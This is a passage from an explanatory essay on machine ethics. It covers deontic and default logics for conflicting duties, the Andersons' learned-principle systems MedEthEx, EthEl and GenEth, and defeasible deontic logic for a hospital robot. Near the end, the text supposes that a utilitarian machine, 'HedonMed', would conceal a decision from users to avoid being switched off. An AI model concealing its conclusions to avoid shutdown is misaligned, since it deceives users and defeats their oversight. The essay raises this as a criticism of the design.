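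The logician Lou Goble restricted inheritance instead. In his logics, O(A) passes on to a consequence B only if A is also permitted, meaning there is no obligation to do ¬A. Line 3 of the bank-robbing argument then fails because the premise O(¬k) means that k is not permitted. One of Goble's systems keeps aggregation in full, so it still derives O(k ∧ ¬k), an obligation to do the impossible, but it does not derive that every act is obligatory. Another also restricts aggregation, to respect the principle that "ought" implies "can". His systems also avoid the subtler kinds of explosion he looked for, such as a single conflict making every act either obligatory or forbidden.

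Goble's logics are too weak when there is no conflict. If you ought to meet your friend and return her book, you can't infer in these logics that you ought to meet her unless you add the premise that doing both is permitted. Adding such premises by hand is risky, because in a complicated set of rules a prohibition may follow only after several inferences, and a permission that contradicts it causes the explosion again. Strasser and colleagues therefore built *adaptive* versions, which treat obligations as free of conflict unless the premises show otherwise. When the premises contain no conflict, these versions give the same results as standard deontic logic.

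All these repairs stop a conflict between two duties from making everything obligatory, but none determines which duty you should follow. They leave you with both a duty to meet your friend and a duty to help, whereas Ross thought you should help.

### Reasons as default rules

A logic needs information about which duty matters more to yield a verdict. *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty, 2007) supplies it by treating a reason as a *default rule*, whose conclusion you may draw unless something defeats it, and ordering the rules by priority. Aleks Knoks's *Moral Principles*, in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Liu, Marra and colleagues, 2021), presents a simple version of this logic. Knoks uses the example of coming across a drowning child on your way to dinner, but the accident works the same way.

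We start with two facts, that you made the promise and that people are hurt. We then write two rules. The promise rule goes from "you promised" to k, and the rescue rule goes from "people are hurt" to h. In this case the rescue rule has the higher priority. The logic takes three steps:

1. Find the rules whose conditions hold. Both do, so both rules are *triggered*.
2. Remove each triggered rule that conflicts with another triggered rule of equal or higher priority. This removes the promise rule.
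3. Whatever follows from the conclusions of the remaining rules is obligatory. This gives O(h).

If you had not known about the accident, only the promise rule would have applied and you would have concluded O(k). Learning of the accident removes that conclusion. Standard deontic logic cannot work like this, because adding premises never cancels a conclusion that already follows. Logics in which it can are called *non-monotonic*. In 2013 Broersen and colleagues still considered it an open question whether such logics suit obligations and permissions.

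Horty's approach fits Ross's theory in several ways. The promise rule is overridden, but its condition still holds, so the promise remains a reason to meet your friend. A designer can add another rule requiring you to make it up to your friend if you promised to come and did not. Knoks proves that the resulting obligations never contradict one another, provided that no single rule requires something impossible.

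Ties are harder to handle. If the two rules have equal priority, each removes the other in Knoks's version and no obligation remains, so you could go home without helping anyone or seeing your friend. Horty's book (2012) develops two deontic logics to capture different intuitions about moral conflict. One keeps both obligations and accepts the dilemma. The other derives only that you ought to do one or the other, which seems the better instruction for a machine.

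### Can a priority order do the weighing?

Ross would have rejected a single fixed order of duties. If the accident has left someone with a grazed knee and your friend is waiting for you to drive her to hospital, you should keep the appointment. But priorities in Horty's logic can vary from case to case, because he allows default rules about priority. One rule might put rescues above appointments when a life is in danger, and a further rule might make an exception to that. Defeasible deontic logic expresses such an order as a *superiority relation* among its rules.

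This makes the order flexible but still requires someone to write general rules for setting it, and Ross thought no such rules existed. A designer could accept such rules as approximations. The Andersons instead had a program learn from cases how to weigh the duties.

A further difficulty is that reasons add up. Ross thought that the duty to obey the law rests partly on gratitude to your country, partly on an implied promise, and partly on the good that the laws do. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house, but on the way you see a driver with a sprained wrist, who once did you a favour, and a passenger who has no way of getting home. Each of these three reasons for stopping may be weaker than your promise, but together they may be stronger. In Knoks's version of the logic, the promise outweighs each reason separately, so you ought to drive on.

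The designer can fix this by adding a rule for the combination and giving it a higher priority. But ten separate considerations have more than a thousand combinations, and each might need its own place in the order. Numerical weights would be more compact, because a program can add them. Adding them can also give the wrong answer, since promising the same thing twice hardly doubles the duty. Ross used numbers in his argument against Moore, but he doubted that we could measure amounts of good exactly. His example of 1,000 and 1,001 units also shows that a priority order alone leaves out how much more good you can do by breaking a promise, which affects whether you should break it. A rule for "people are hurt" is therefore too coarse unless it distinguishes a sprain from a severed artery.

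### Reasons that lose their force

A reason can also disappear. Suppose someone made you promise to meet them by threatening to hurt you. Most people would say that you owe them nothing. The threat *undercuts* the promise, which means that it removes the promise's force as a reason. If we instead described this as a conflict between the promise and a weightier rule against giving in to threats, the promise would still count for something, and you might even owe the other person an apology for not turning up.

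Horty's theory covers both undercutting and *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons to disregard other reasons. In Knoks's model, a designer adds an "unless" clause to the promise rule, so that the rule doesn't apply if the other person used threats. The difference between an outweighed promise and an undercut one matters for a machine that must deal with people afterwards, because only breaking an outweighed promise calls for an apology.

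If rules can have "unless" clauses, we might use those clauses to settle every conflict, without priorities. Philosophers disagree about whether moral principles work this way. On the *contributory* view, a principle states only what counts for or against an act, as Ross's duties do. On the *hedged* view, a principle states what you ought to do but includes exceptions, so that at most one principle in an apparent conflict applies. An example is "Keep your promises, unless people are hurt and need your help", though a realistic principle would need many more exceptions.

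Knoks shows that, in simple models, each of these views can reproduce the other, though philosophers usually present them as rivals. To turn contributory rules into hedged ones, you add to each rule an exception for the condition of every conflicting rule of equal or higher priority. In the accident case, this adds "unless people are hurt" to the promise rule and leaves the rescue rule unchanged. Both sets of rules yield O(h), and in both the promise is still a reason, though a defeated one. You can also recover a set of priorities from the hedged rules, as long as the exceptions only settle conflicts between rules.

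The match breaks down if one fact both supports a stronger rule and undercuts a weaker one. In Knoks's example, which concerns belief, an object looks red to you, but an infallible oracle tells you it is blue. The oracle's word outweighs the evidence of your eyes, and perhaps also stops your eyes from counting as evidence at all. Distinguishing this case from ordinary outweighing requires a theory with both priorities and exceptions. Knoks concedes that such examples are controversial and that the models are too simple to settle the philosophical dispute.

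For a programmer, the two systems differ mainly in how they are maintained. To add a new duty to a hedged system, you have to find every rule it should sometimes defeat and add an exception to each. In a contributory system, you add one rule, but you also have to specify how it relates to the others.

### The particularist objection

Moral particularists doubt that either kind of principle can work. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes their view that reasons depend so heavily on context that no finite formula can state when a feature is a reason for or against an act, or how the reasons in a situation combine. Ross also thought that no formula takes us from the reasons to the verdict, but he held that the fact that an act keeps a promise always counts in its favour. Particularists deny this, and the promise made under threat seems to support them.

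Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, argued that there are no moral principles because reasons change with context. Horty examined this argument using his logic of default rules, in which a promise can be a reason in one situation and not in another, yet general rules determine when that happens. Reasons can therefore vary with context even if there are moral principles. This does not settle the particularist's stronger claim that the list of things that can undercut a reason is endless.

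If any feature can be a reason in a suitable context, the colour of your shoelaces seems to have the same status as someone's pain. Some particularists respond to this problem by saying that certain features are reasons by default, while others need a special context. *Turning on Default Reasons* (McKeever and Ridge 2007) argues that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to solve the problem. Others base default reasons on what we can normally expect. *Particularism and Default Reasons* (Vayrynen 2004) replies that how often such a reason holds then depends on what the world happens to be like, which no theory of reasons should try to settle. It concludes that default reasons do not favour particularism over its rivals.

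A defender of Ross can also say that words extracted by a threat are not a promise, so the principle about promises has no exception here. Ross himself remarked that it is not easy to determine exactly what a promise is. The defender's reply preserves the principle, but a programmer who adopts it must define "promise" in a way that excludes cases of threat, deception and misunderstanding, and that definition could become as long as the list of exceptions it replaces.

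## The Andersons' systems that learn how to weigh duties

Ross left the weighing of duties to judgement, and putting the duties in a priority order only moves that judgement from the agent to the designer. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, thought that a program could find a rule for weighing duties if ethicists gave it the right answers to a few cases. From 2004 they built a series of programs, most of them for medicine and the care of elderly people.

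### From moral arithmetic to competing duties

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, implements *hedonistic act utilitarianism* rather than Ross's theory. Hedonistic act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, described it as "moral arithmetic", which made it an obvious theory to program.

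*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains how Jeremy works. The user estimates how much pleasure each action would bring each person, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and enters the likelihood as very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). For each action, the program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. It then displays the action or actions with the highest total.

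In Ross's accident example, stopping is somewhat likely to benefit the injured driver greatly (2 × 0.5 = 1) and very likely to annoy your friend a little (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), for a total of 0.2. If you drive on, both signs change and the total is −0.2, so Jeremy recommends stopping. Your promise affects the total only through your friend's annoyance.

Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as people do, since it calculates exactly and impartially. They stopped using it because most ethicists reject it. One objection is that it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They continued to grade each effect on a numerical scale.

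In 2005 the Andersons described a prototype that implemented Ross's theory. The simplest way to extend Jeremy's arithmetic to several duties is to weight each duty's score and add up the results, but they found that weights could not capture how the duties relate to each other. Their next program learned a different kind of rule.

### How MedEthEx learns a principle

MedEthEx, short for Medical Ethics Expert, gives advice on a single type of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The system weighs three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: non-maleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for autonomy.

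An ethicist scores each action on each duty with an integer from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction, with 0 if the action neither satisfies nor violates the duty. For autonomy, trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1. Accepting the patient's refusal of treatment scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A fully autonomous patient understands the situation and decides without outside pressure or inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

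Suppose a patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and he refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Trying again to persuade him scores (2, 2, −1) for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and accepting his refusal scores (−2, −2, 2). The ethicist judges that the health worker should accept the refusal, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives (−4, −4, 3).

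The Andersons call this set of differences a *case*. This one is positive because it is the better action's values minus the worse action's. Swapping the two actions gives a negative case, (4, 4, −3). They trained MedEthEx on four positive cases and the corresponding negative ones.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
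| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The program then uses *inductive logic programming*, a form of machine learning that searches for if–then rules, written in logic, that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Here each rule, or *clause*, sets a minimum for the difference in each duty.

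We can follow the search for the antibiotic case. A clause whose minimums are all −4 covers every case, positive or negative, so the program has to raise some of them. The autonomy differences in the four negative cases are −3, −2, 2 and 2. Raising the minimum for autonomy to 3 therefore excludes all the negative cases and keeps the antibiotic case. It also loses the other three positive cases, so the program adds more clauses to cover them. MedEthEx ended up with four, and one action is preferable to another if any of them holds:

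- Autonomy is at least 3.
- Non-maleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.
- Non-maleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2.
- Beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

To give advice on a new case, a theorem prover checks whether these clauses make either action preferable. In ordinary language, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either let the patient come to some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. This is the *decision principle* that Ross's theory lacked, at least for one dilemma. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, believe that it was implicit in ethicists' verdicts but that nobody had stated it before.

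The same table shows why weights fail. Let n, b and a be positive weights for the three duties. The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so n + b must be greater than a. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4n + 4b, so a must be greater than n + b, which contradicts the first condition.

However, this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 11, 6 and 10 would give the same verdicts as the learned principle in every possible case. The Andersons' scale puts only one point between a fully autonomous decision and a doubtful one, and in the antibiotic case that point has to outweigh a death. A clause can test for that difference separately, so nobody has to work out how much higher a fully autonomous decision should score.

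### What four cases can show

MedEthEx distinguishes three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit and two of autonomy, which makes 18 possible combinations. Anderson and colleagues trained it on four of them and reported that the learned principle also gave the correct answer for the other 14.

But 12 of those 14 answers follow from the training cases by common sense. If the health worker should respect a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will die, the worker should also respect one in the eight combinations where less is at stake. If a doubtful refusal of a slight benefit should stand, so should a doubtful refusal of no benefit. And if slight harm together with a slight loss of benefit justifies trying again, so do the three combinations where one or both are greater.

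That leaves two combinations, in which a doubtful refusal would lead to slight or severe harm without any loss of benefit. The learned principle recommends trying again in both, because the learning program favors clauses that restrict as few duties as possible, and its clause about harm therefore places no restriction on benefit. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point out that other sets of clauses would also fit.

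One alternative is to add the level of harm to the level of lost benefit, and challenge a doubtful refusal if the total is at least two. This fits all four training cases and differs from the learned principle only when there is slight harm and no lost benefit. Anderson and colleagues say that their principle supports Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to help them. But the training cases are equally compatible with treating the two alike, so any support comes from the ethicist's verdict on that one combination. The experiment shows that the method can turn a few verdicts into a readable rule, but it provides very little evidence about how well the method generalises.

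### EthEl and the medication reminder

EthEl, the Ethical Eldercare System, acts autonomously on the principle that MedEthEx learned. It decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to contact a supervisor instead of reminding the patient again.

The scores change as time passes. Lucas and Comstock (2015), who discuss the system as part of a utilitarian critique in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, give the example of Edith, a patient who is an hour late with her medicine but in no danger. A reminder scores (0, 0, −1) because it can only annoy her. The harm that a reminder could prevent increases with time, so the score becomes (1, 1, −1) a few hours later and then (2, 2, −1).

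*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes EthEl as adding up the three numbers for each action and choosing the higher total, but the learned clauses work differently. In the antibiotic case, trying again would total 3 and accepting the refusal would total −2, so addition would favor overriding the patient's religious objection. Under the autonomy clause, the objection stands. Because of that clause, EthEl can never override a fully autonomous refusal, however dangerous the refusal becomes. It can act on Edith's behalf only if the score for leaving her alone reflects a refusal that is less than fully autonomous.

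The Andersons also put a principle of this kind on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they write that they believe this prototype was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

### GenEth and the comparison with ethicists

The Andersons chose the duties and the scale for MedEthEx and EthEl in advance. Their program GenEth develops both in a dialogue with an ethicist (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, followed by example cases, and names the ethically relevant features of each action. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if the better action has more of it, as with respect for autonomy, and a duty to minimise it if the better action has less, as with harm.

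If an ethicist gives different answers to two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects a contradiction. The ethicist then has to identify what distinguishes the cases and add it as a feature or a finer degree.

One of its dilemmas is whether a car's automated control should take over from the driver. The ethicist specified five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. If a driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist preferred taking control, so the case is represented by subtracting the second set of scores from the first, which gives (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). In three of the other five cases, the car should also take over: when the driver is speeding for no good reason,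 is about to hit a person without braking, or is heading for a bale of hay and cannot brake in time without being hit by the vehicle behind. In the remaining two, it should leave the driver alone because he is changing lanes to avoid an object or speeding to get a passenger to hospital.

From these six cases GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if any of these conditions holds:

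- It scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane.
- It scores at least 1 point higher on preventing collisions.
- It scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm to people.
- It scores at least 1 point higher on the speed limit, and at most 1 point lower on preventing harm.
- It scores at most 1 point lower on each of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the system would hit the child if it took control and kept the car in the lane. Taking control is preferable under the condition about lanes, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the condition about harm. The principle therefore contradicts itself on an easily foreseen case, even though it fits every training case. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything an assisted-driving system must do, and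 expect further cases to refine the principle. Adding this one would require GenEth to tighten the condition about lanes. The principle is short enough that a reader can find this fault just by reading it.

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth in four domains: medication reminding, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth's principle for medication reminding permits notifying the supervisor whenever this scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm, whatever the effect on autonomy. The autonomy scale runs only from −1 to 1, so it has no separate level for a fully autonomous decision. A robot using this principle would report a harmful refusal made on religious grounds, whereas under MedEthEx a doctor should accept the same refusal. Reporting a refusal may well be less intrusive than arguing with the patient, but EthEl treats the two as equivalent.

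Anderson and Anderson evaluated the principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists each answered 28 questions drawn from the four domains. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and on every question a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

The questions were a lenient test, because GenEth had already trained on about 60% of them. One of the five judges was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. The treatment dilemma caused the most disagreement, even though the Andersons had first chosen biomedical ethics because they expected more agreement there than in other fields. They replied that autonomous machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area.

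### The value-driven agent

The Andersons' later robots apply a principle to all their ethically significant actions. In a scenario from *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, a robot called ETHEL works in a home for elderly people. It can charge its batteries, visit residents, fetch things, give reminders and call a nurse. Each action has a current score for each duty, including a duty to maintain itself.

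At first ETHEL's batteries are low, so charging ranks highest. Once they are full, ETHEL starts visiting residents. When someone in distress asks for a nurse, finding one becomes the top priority. Later a resident who is busy talking puts off taking a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and ETHEL accepts the delay. By the second reminder he will soon be in pain without the medicine, so when he ignores the robot, it goes to find a nurse.

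To choose an action, the robot updates the scores, sorts the actions and carries out the top one. *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, explains that the learned principle can serve as the comparison in the sorting because it determines whether one action is preferable to another. Their *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) reports that they implemented the approach in both a simulated and a real robot.

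In this design, ethics can give the robot a reason to act, whereas a filter on forbidden actions can only stop it. The robot also does not have to recognise which situations are ethical, since every choice goes through the same principle. But sorting the actions requires a consistent comparison. If a principle makes each of two actions preferable to the other, as in the example of the child, the action ranked first may depend on the order in which the program compares them. A designer can look for such contradictions in advance, because the principle is a list of numerical bounds.

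The robot can also justify its choice by citing the clause that decided it and the training cases behind that clause. The Andersons chose inductive logic programming partly for this reason. The method also works with few examples, which suits a field where cases with agreed answers are scarce.

### Who sets the numbers

A learned principle can only be as good as the scores it receives. In MedEthEx, the doctor answers questions about the patient, and the program converts the answers into scores using knowledge that ethicists have supplied, so the doctor doesn't have to choose integers. But the doctor still has to judge whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous.

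In the antibiotic case, the advice depends on that judgement, which someone has to make before applying the logic, as with the car left two streets away. Anderson and colleagues treat the patient's long-standing religious belief as compatible with full autonomy. But they also list irrational fears and values that are likely to change among the things that reduce autonomy. A doctor who put this belief in that category would score accepting the refusal at +1 instead of +2. The case would then be (−4, −4, 2), and the advice would change from accepting the refusal to challenging it.

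A learned model might supply these scores from a conversation with the patient. A person could then inspect the scores and the principle separately, and correct whichever was wrong. That person would still need good judgement to notice if the model had scored a patient's firm belief as a passing fear.

### When ethicists disagree

The method also needs ethicists who agree on the training cases. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson give three replies to the worry that ethicists disagree too much. First, most ethicists reject relativism, and contentious issues such as abortion distract from the many settled questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. Second, where disagreement remains, scoring the cases will at least show whether people disagree about the features, their degree or their relative importance. Third, machines should probably not act at all where ethicists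 have no consensus.

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, raise the usual objection that refusing to choose is also a choice. They also argue that moral intuitions respond to irrelevant details and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no better than other people's. Their evidence about professionals is weak because, as they acknowledge, the review they cite concerns whether ethicists live by their beliefs, not whether those beliefs are sound.

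The Andersons can answer the point about refusing to choose by deciding in advance where to use a machine and having it pass difficult cases to a person. This works for an adviser like MedEthEx, but not for a car that has half a second to react.

In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with two philosophers, Susan Anderson said that she had previously opposed autonomous machines wherever life and death were at stake, but now thought driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers. She also thought people might accept the cars if the public voted on how they should behave in a fatal emergency. Letting the public vote is practical, but it replaces the consensus of ethicists with a majority of the public, which may want something that most ethicists consider wrong. Both Andersons still maintained that ethicists have expertise other people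 lack.

### A Kantian alternative

Hooker and Kim also think that the Andersons' scores misrepresent autonomy. In their example, a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

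This objection assumes that the system adds up the scores. The Andersons' clauses can protect autonomy without giving it a huge score, just as MedEthEx protects a fully autonomous refusal against any amount of harm or lost benefit. The objection still identifies a problem with the scale. Anderson and colleagues combine an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into one integer, so someone must decide whether benefits to ten people and to ten thousand both count as +2.

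Hooker and Kim propose to derive a machine's rules from the consistency of the reasons behind them, without consulting intuitions about cases. They treat an action as part of a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this" and test the plan in three ways:

- *Generalisation:* you must be able to believe rationally that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. Stealing a watch because you can get away with it fails, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did so.
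- *Autonomy:* the plan must not interfere with other people's plans. If someone plans to cross the road when no cars are coming, you may not drag them back from an empty road, but you may pull them out of the path of a car they have not seen.
- *Utility:* you must be able to believe rationally that the plan produces at least as much utility as any alternative that passes the other two tests.

Hooker and Kim discuss a patient who will not take a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable. The Andersons conclude that the machine should not notify the supervisor, because doing so would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that notification does not stop the patient from doing anything he plans to do. He may prefer the supervisor not to know, but they do not count a preference as a plan. Since they assume that notifying would do more good, their tests favour it. If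 the patient would lose privileges that he plans to use as a result, the institution would need his informed consent beforehand.

Many people would say that autonomy includes controlling who knows about your medical decisions. Hooker and Kim's definition excludes this, and it is hard to see how to judge that definition without intuitions about such cases. People also still have to identify the real reasons behind each rule and decide what it is rational to believe.

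Susan Anderson rejected Asimov's laws because they rank duties, which makes the top duty absolute. The same objection applies to Hooker and Kim, who consider utility only after a plan has passed their test for autonomy. Taken literally, that test seems to forbid pushing past someone who is blocking your way to a drowning child.

### Do needed exceptions beg the question?

The Andersons prefer Ross's theory partly because it allows for "needed exceptions" to simpler theories. Lucas and Comstock, arguing from the utilitarian side, object that this begs the question. Utilitarians and Rossians disagree about whether exceptions to utilitarianism are justified, so the Andersons cannot assume they are when arguing for Ross's theory.

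The Andersons' best answer is that they do not assume several duties from the start. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they planned a learning process committed to at least one duty and allowed that there might be only one. GenEth adds features only when the cases require them, so in principle it could arrive at a utilitarian rule. But its cases come with ethicists' verdicts, and if those verdicts already contain the disputed exceptions, the learned principle will too. The Andersons would have to defend using intuitions as evidence, as Ross did. Lucas and Comstock also begin with considered moral judgements, so their real disagreement with the Andersons is about when a theory may overrule such judgements.

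*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes an imaginary machine called HedonMed, which looks for actions that produce enough happiness overall, not necessarily the most. It gives weight to autonomy because people are happier when they control their own lives. The paper predicts that HedonMed would at first behave much like EthEl, but would override an autonomous patient on the rare occasions when welfare required it. The two machines could therefore act differently in the antibiotic case.

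The technology for HedonMed did not exist when Lucas and Comstock wrote, and they considered it reasonable to give machines rules of thumb in the meantime. Their design is also troubling because, if HedonMed calculated that people would find one of its decisions so inhumane that they would switch it off, it would have a decisive reason not to reveal that decision. Users could then not tell from its advice what it had concluded. A user who distrusts EthEl's advice can read the four clauses and check the advice against the scores.

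## Rules with exceptions in defeasible deontic logic

EthEl's four clauses are short because they cover a single kind of dilemma. A hospital's rulebook or a statute covers many kinds, usually with general rules, exceptions, and provisions for what happens when someone breaks a rule. *Defeasible deontic logic*, developed by the computer scientist Guido Governatori, the legal theorist Antonino Rotolo and their colleagues, follows this structure closely. As with Horty's default rules, a rule's conclusion holds unless a contrary rule or an exception prevails. The logic also has separate rules for obligation and permission, and a way to state what someone must do after breaking a rule.

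### The parts of a theory

The logic reasons from a *defeasible theory*, which can contain five kinds of information:

- *Facts* are statements that nobody disputes, such as "the robot is in a corridor".
- *Strict rules* have conclusions that follow without exception whenever their conditions hold.
- *Defeasible rules*, written with the arrow ⇒, have conclusions that normally follow but can give way.
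- *Defeaters*, written with ⇝, can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.
- The *superiority relation*, written >, is a list of pairs of rules showing which one wins if they conflict.

Rules also differ in the kind of conclusion they produce. A regulative rule produces an obligation or a permission, while a constitutive rule makes one thing count as another. For example, *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo, 2022) includes a rule under which a person younger than 18 counts as a minor.

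Here is a small theory for the hospital robot that has to keep a corridor clear.

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | A robot in a corridor must not wait there. | corridor ⇒ O(¬wait) |
| r2 | A robot may wait to let a stretcher pass. | stretcher ⇒ P(wait) |
| r3 | A robot must not wait in front of a fire door. | door ⇒ O(¬wait) |
| r4 | A robot that waits where it must not has to report it. | O(¬wait), wait ⇒ O(report) |
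| r5 | A robot must wait if a nurse orders it to. | order ⇒ O(wait) |

The superiority relation contains two pairs, r2 > r1 and r3 > r2. The permission for stretchers is therefore an exception to the prohibition, and the rule about fire doors is an exception to that exception. The hospital left r5 unranked by mistake.

### How to prove an obligation

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, define when a theory proves an obligation. A rule *applies* when all its conditions hold. A plain condition, such as "corridor", must be a fact, and a condition such as O(¬wait) must be an obligation that the theory has already proved. The theory proves O(A) if it passes two tests:

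1. At least one obligation rule for A applies.
2. Every rule for ¬A either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule for A that does.

In the second test, the rules for ¬A include permissions and defeaters, which only an obligation rule can defeat. The rule that wins this test can differ from the one that passed the first, so different rules for A can together satisfy both tests.

A theory *refutes* O(A) if it can show that one of these tests fails, either because no obligation rule for A applies or because some rule for ¬A applies and no stronger applicable rule beats it. Refuting O(wait) does not prove O(¬wait), since the robot may be free to do either. Circular rules can leave O(wait) neither proved nor refuted, as happens when the only rule about waiting is "if you ought to wait, you ought to wait".

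The test for an express permission is similar. A permissive rule for A must apply, and every obligation rule for ¬A must either fail to apply or be defeated by a stronger applicable rule for A. Permissive rules for ¬A do not affect the result, because permission to wait does not conflict with permission to move on.

### Running the example

Suppose the robot meets a stretcher in front of a fire door in the corridor and waits. The facts are corridor, stretcher, door and wait.

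1. r1 and r3 both apply, so O(¬wait) passes the first test.
2. The rules for waiting are r2 and r5. No nurse has given an order, so r5 does not apply. r2 applies but loses to r3.
3. The theory therefore proves O(¬wait).
4. r4 now applies, because O(¬wait) holds and the robot is waiting. No rule opposes reporting.
5. The theory proves O(report).

Without the fire door, r3 no longer applies and nothing beats r2, so the theory refutes O(¬wait). Because r2 also beats r1, the theory proves that the robot may wait. Rule r4 does not apply because there is no prohibition to violate.

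The same tests give the verdicts for other situations.

| Situation | Waiting forbidden | Waiting obligatory | Waiting expressly permitted | Must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a storeroom, waiting | No | No | No | No |
| In a corridor, moving | Yes | No | No | No |
| In a corridor with a stretcher, waiting | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same, in front of a fire door | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| In a corridor on a nurse's order, waiting | No | No | No | No |

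The logic distinguishes a duty that an exception overrides from one that the robot violates. The robot has a violation to report if it blocks the fire door, but not if it waits for a stretcher in an ordinary stretch of corridor.

Once r2 defeats r1, however, no conclusion records that the prohibition had any weight. A hospital that wanted the robot to tell staff about a justified delay would have to add a rule for that.

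### Weak and strong permission

An action is weakly permitted when the theory refutes the obligation not to do it. It is strongly permitted when the theory proves an express permission. A strong permission implies a weak one. In the table, waiting is weakly permitted wherever it is not forbidden, but strongly permitted only for the stretcher in the ordinary stretch of corridor.

The square of obligation and permission in the first section included the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. This holds for weak permission but not for strong permission. For example, the robot in front of the fire door must move on, so moving on is weakly permitted, but it is not strongly permitted because no rule expressly allows it.

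The two kinds of permission also behave differently when someone adds a rule. If the hospital forbids robots to wait in storerooms, the weak permission to wait there disappears. Suppose it instead forbids them to wait near the operating theatres, but does not rank this new rule against r2. A robot that meets a stretcher there may still wait, because r2 blocks the prohibition. The permission is now only weak, since neither rule overrides the other.

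Some legal provisions depend on which kind of permission a person has. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, give an example with three tax rules. Anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a 12-month period must pay tax there on their worldwide income. Citizens of countries with a tax treaty are exempt if they keep their fiscal residence at home, and this exemption is a strong permission. Anyone who is exempt for some other reason and chooses not to pay in Italy must declare where they do pay. A program with only one kind of permission could not determine who must make this declaration.

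An exception should not be written as an obligation. Governatori and colleagues consider a rule against U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. If the exception is an obligation rule and overrides the prohibition, every driver who sees the sign has to make a U-turn. A defeater avoids this because it can only block the prohibition. Permissive rules such as r2 have almost the same effect, but the main difference is that they can contain an ordered list. The US Copyright Act, for example, entitles a copyright owner to actual damages or, if the owner prefers, a statutory sum.

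The nurse's order shows what happens when two unranked obligation rules conflict. Rules r1 and r5 block each other, so waiting and moving on are both weakly permitted. Governatori and Mullins considered three possible verdicts for such a tie: both actions are permitted, neither is, or the question has no answer. They chose the first for legal reasoning, because a judge cannot refuse to decide and may have to apply another rule that depends on the permission. By contrast, *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018) recasts a variant of the logic as arguments that attack one another. In that framework, two claims remain undetermined if their arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them.

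Treating both actions as permitted keeps the theory consistent, but the nurse presumably did not mean the order to be optional. Before the robot meets such a case, the designer should look for conflicting rules that are not ranked against each other.

### Compensation chains

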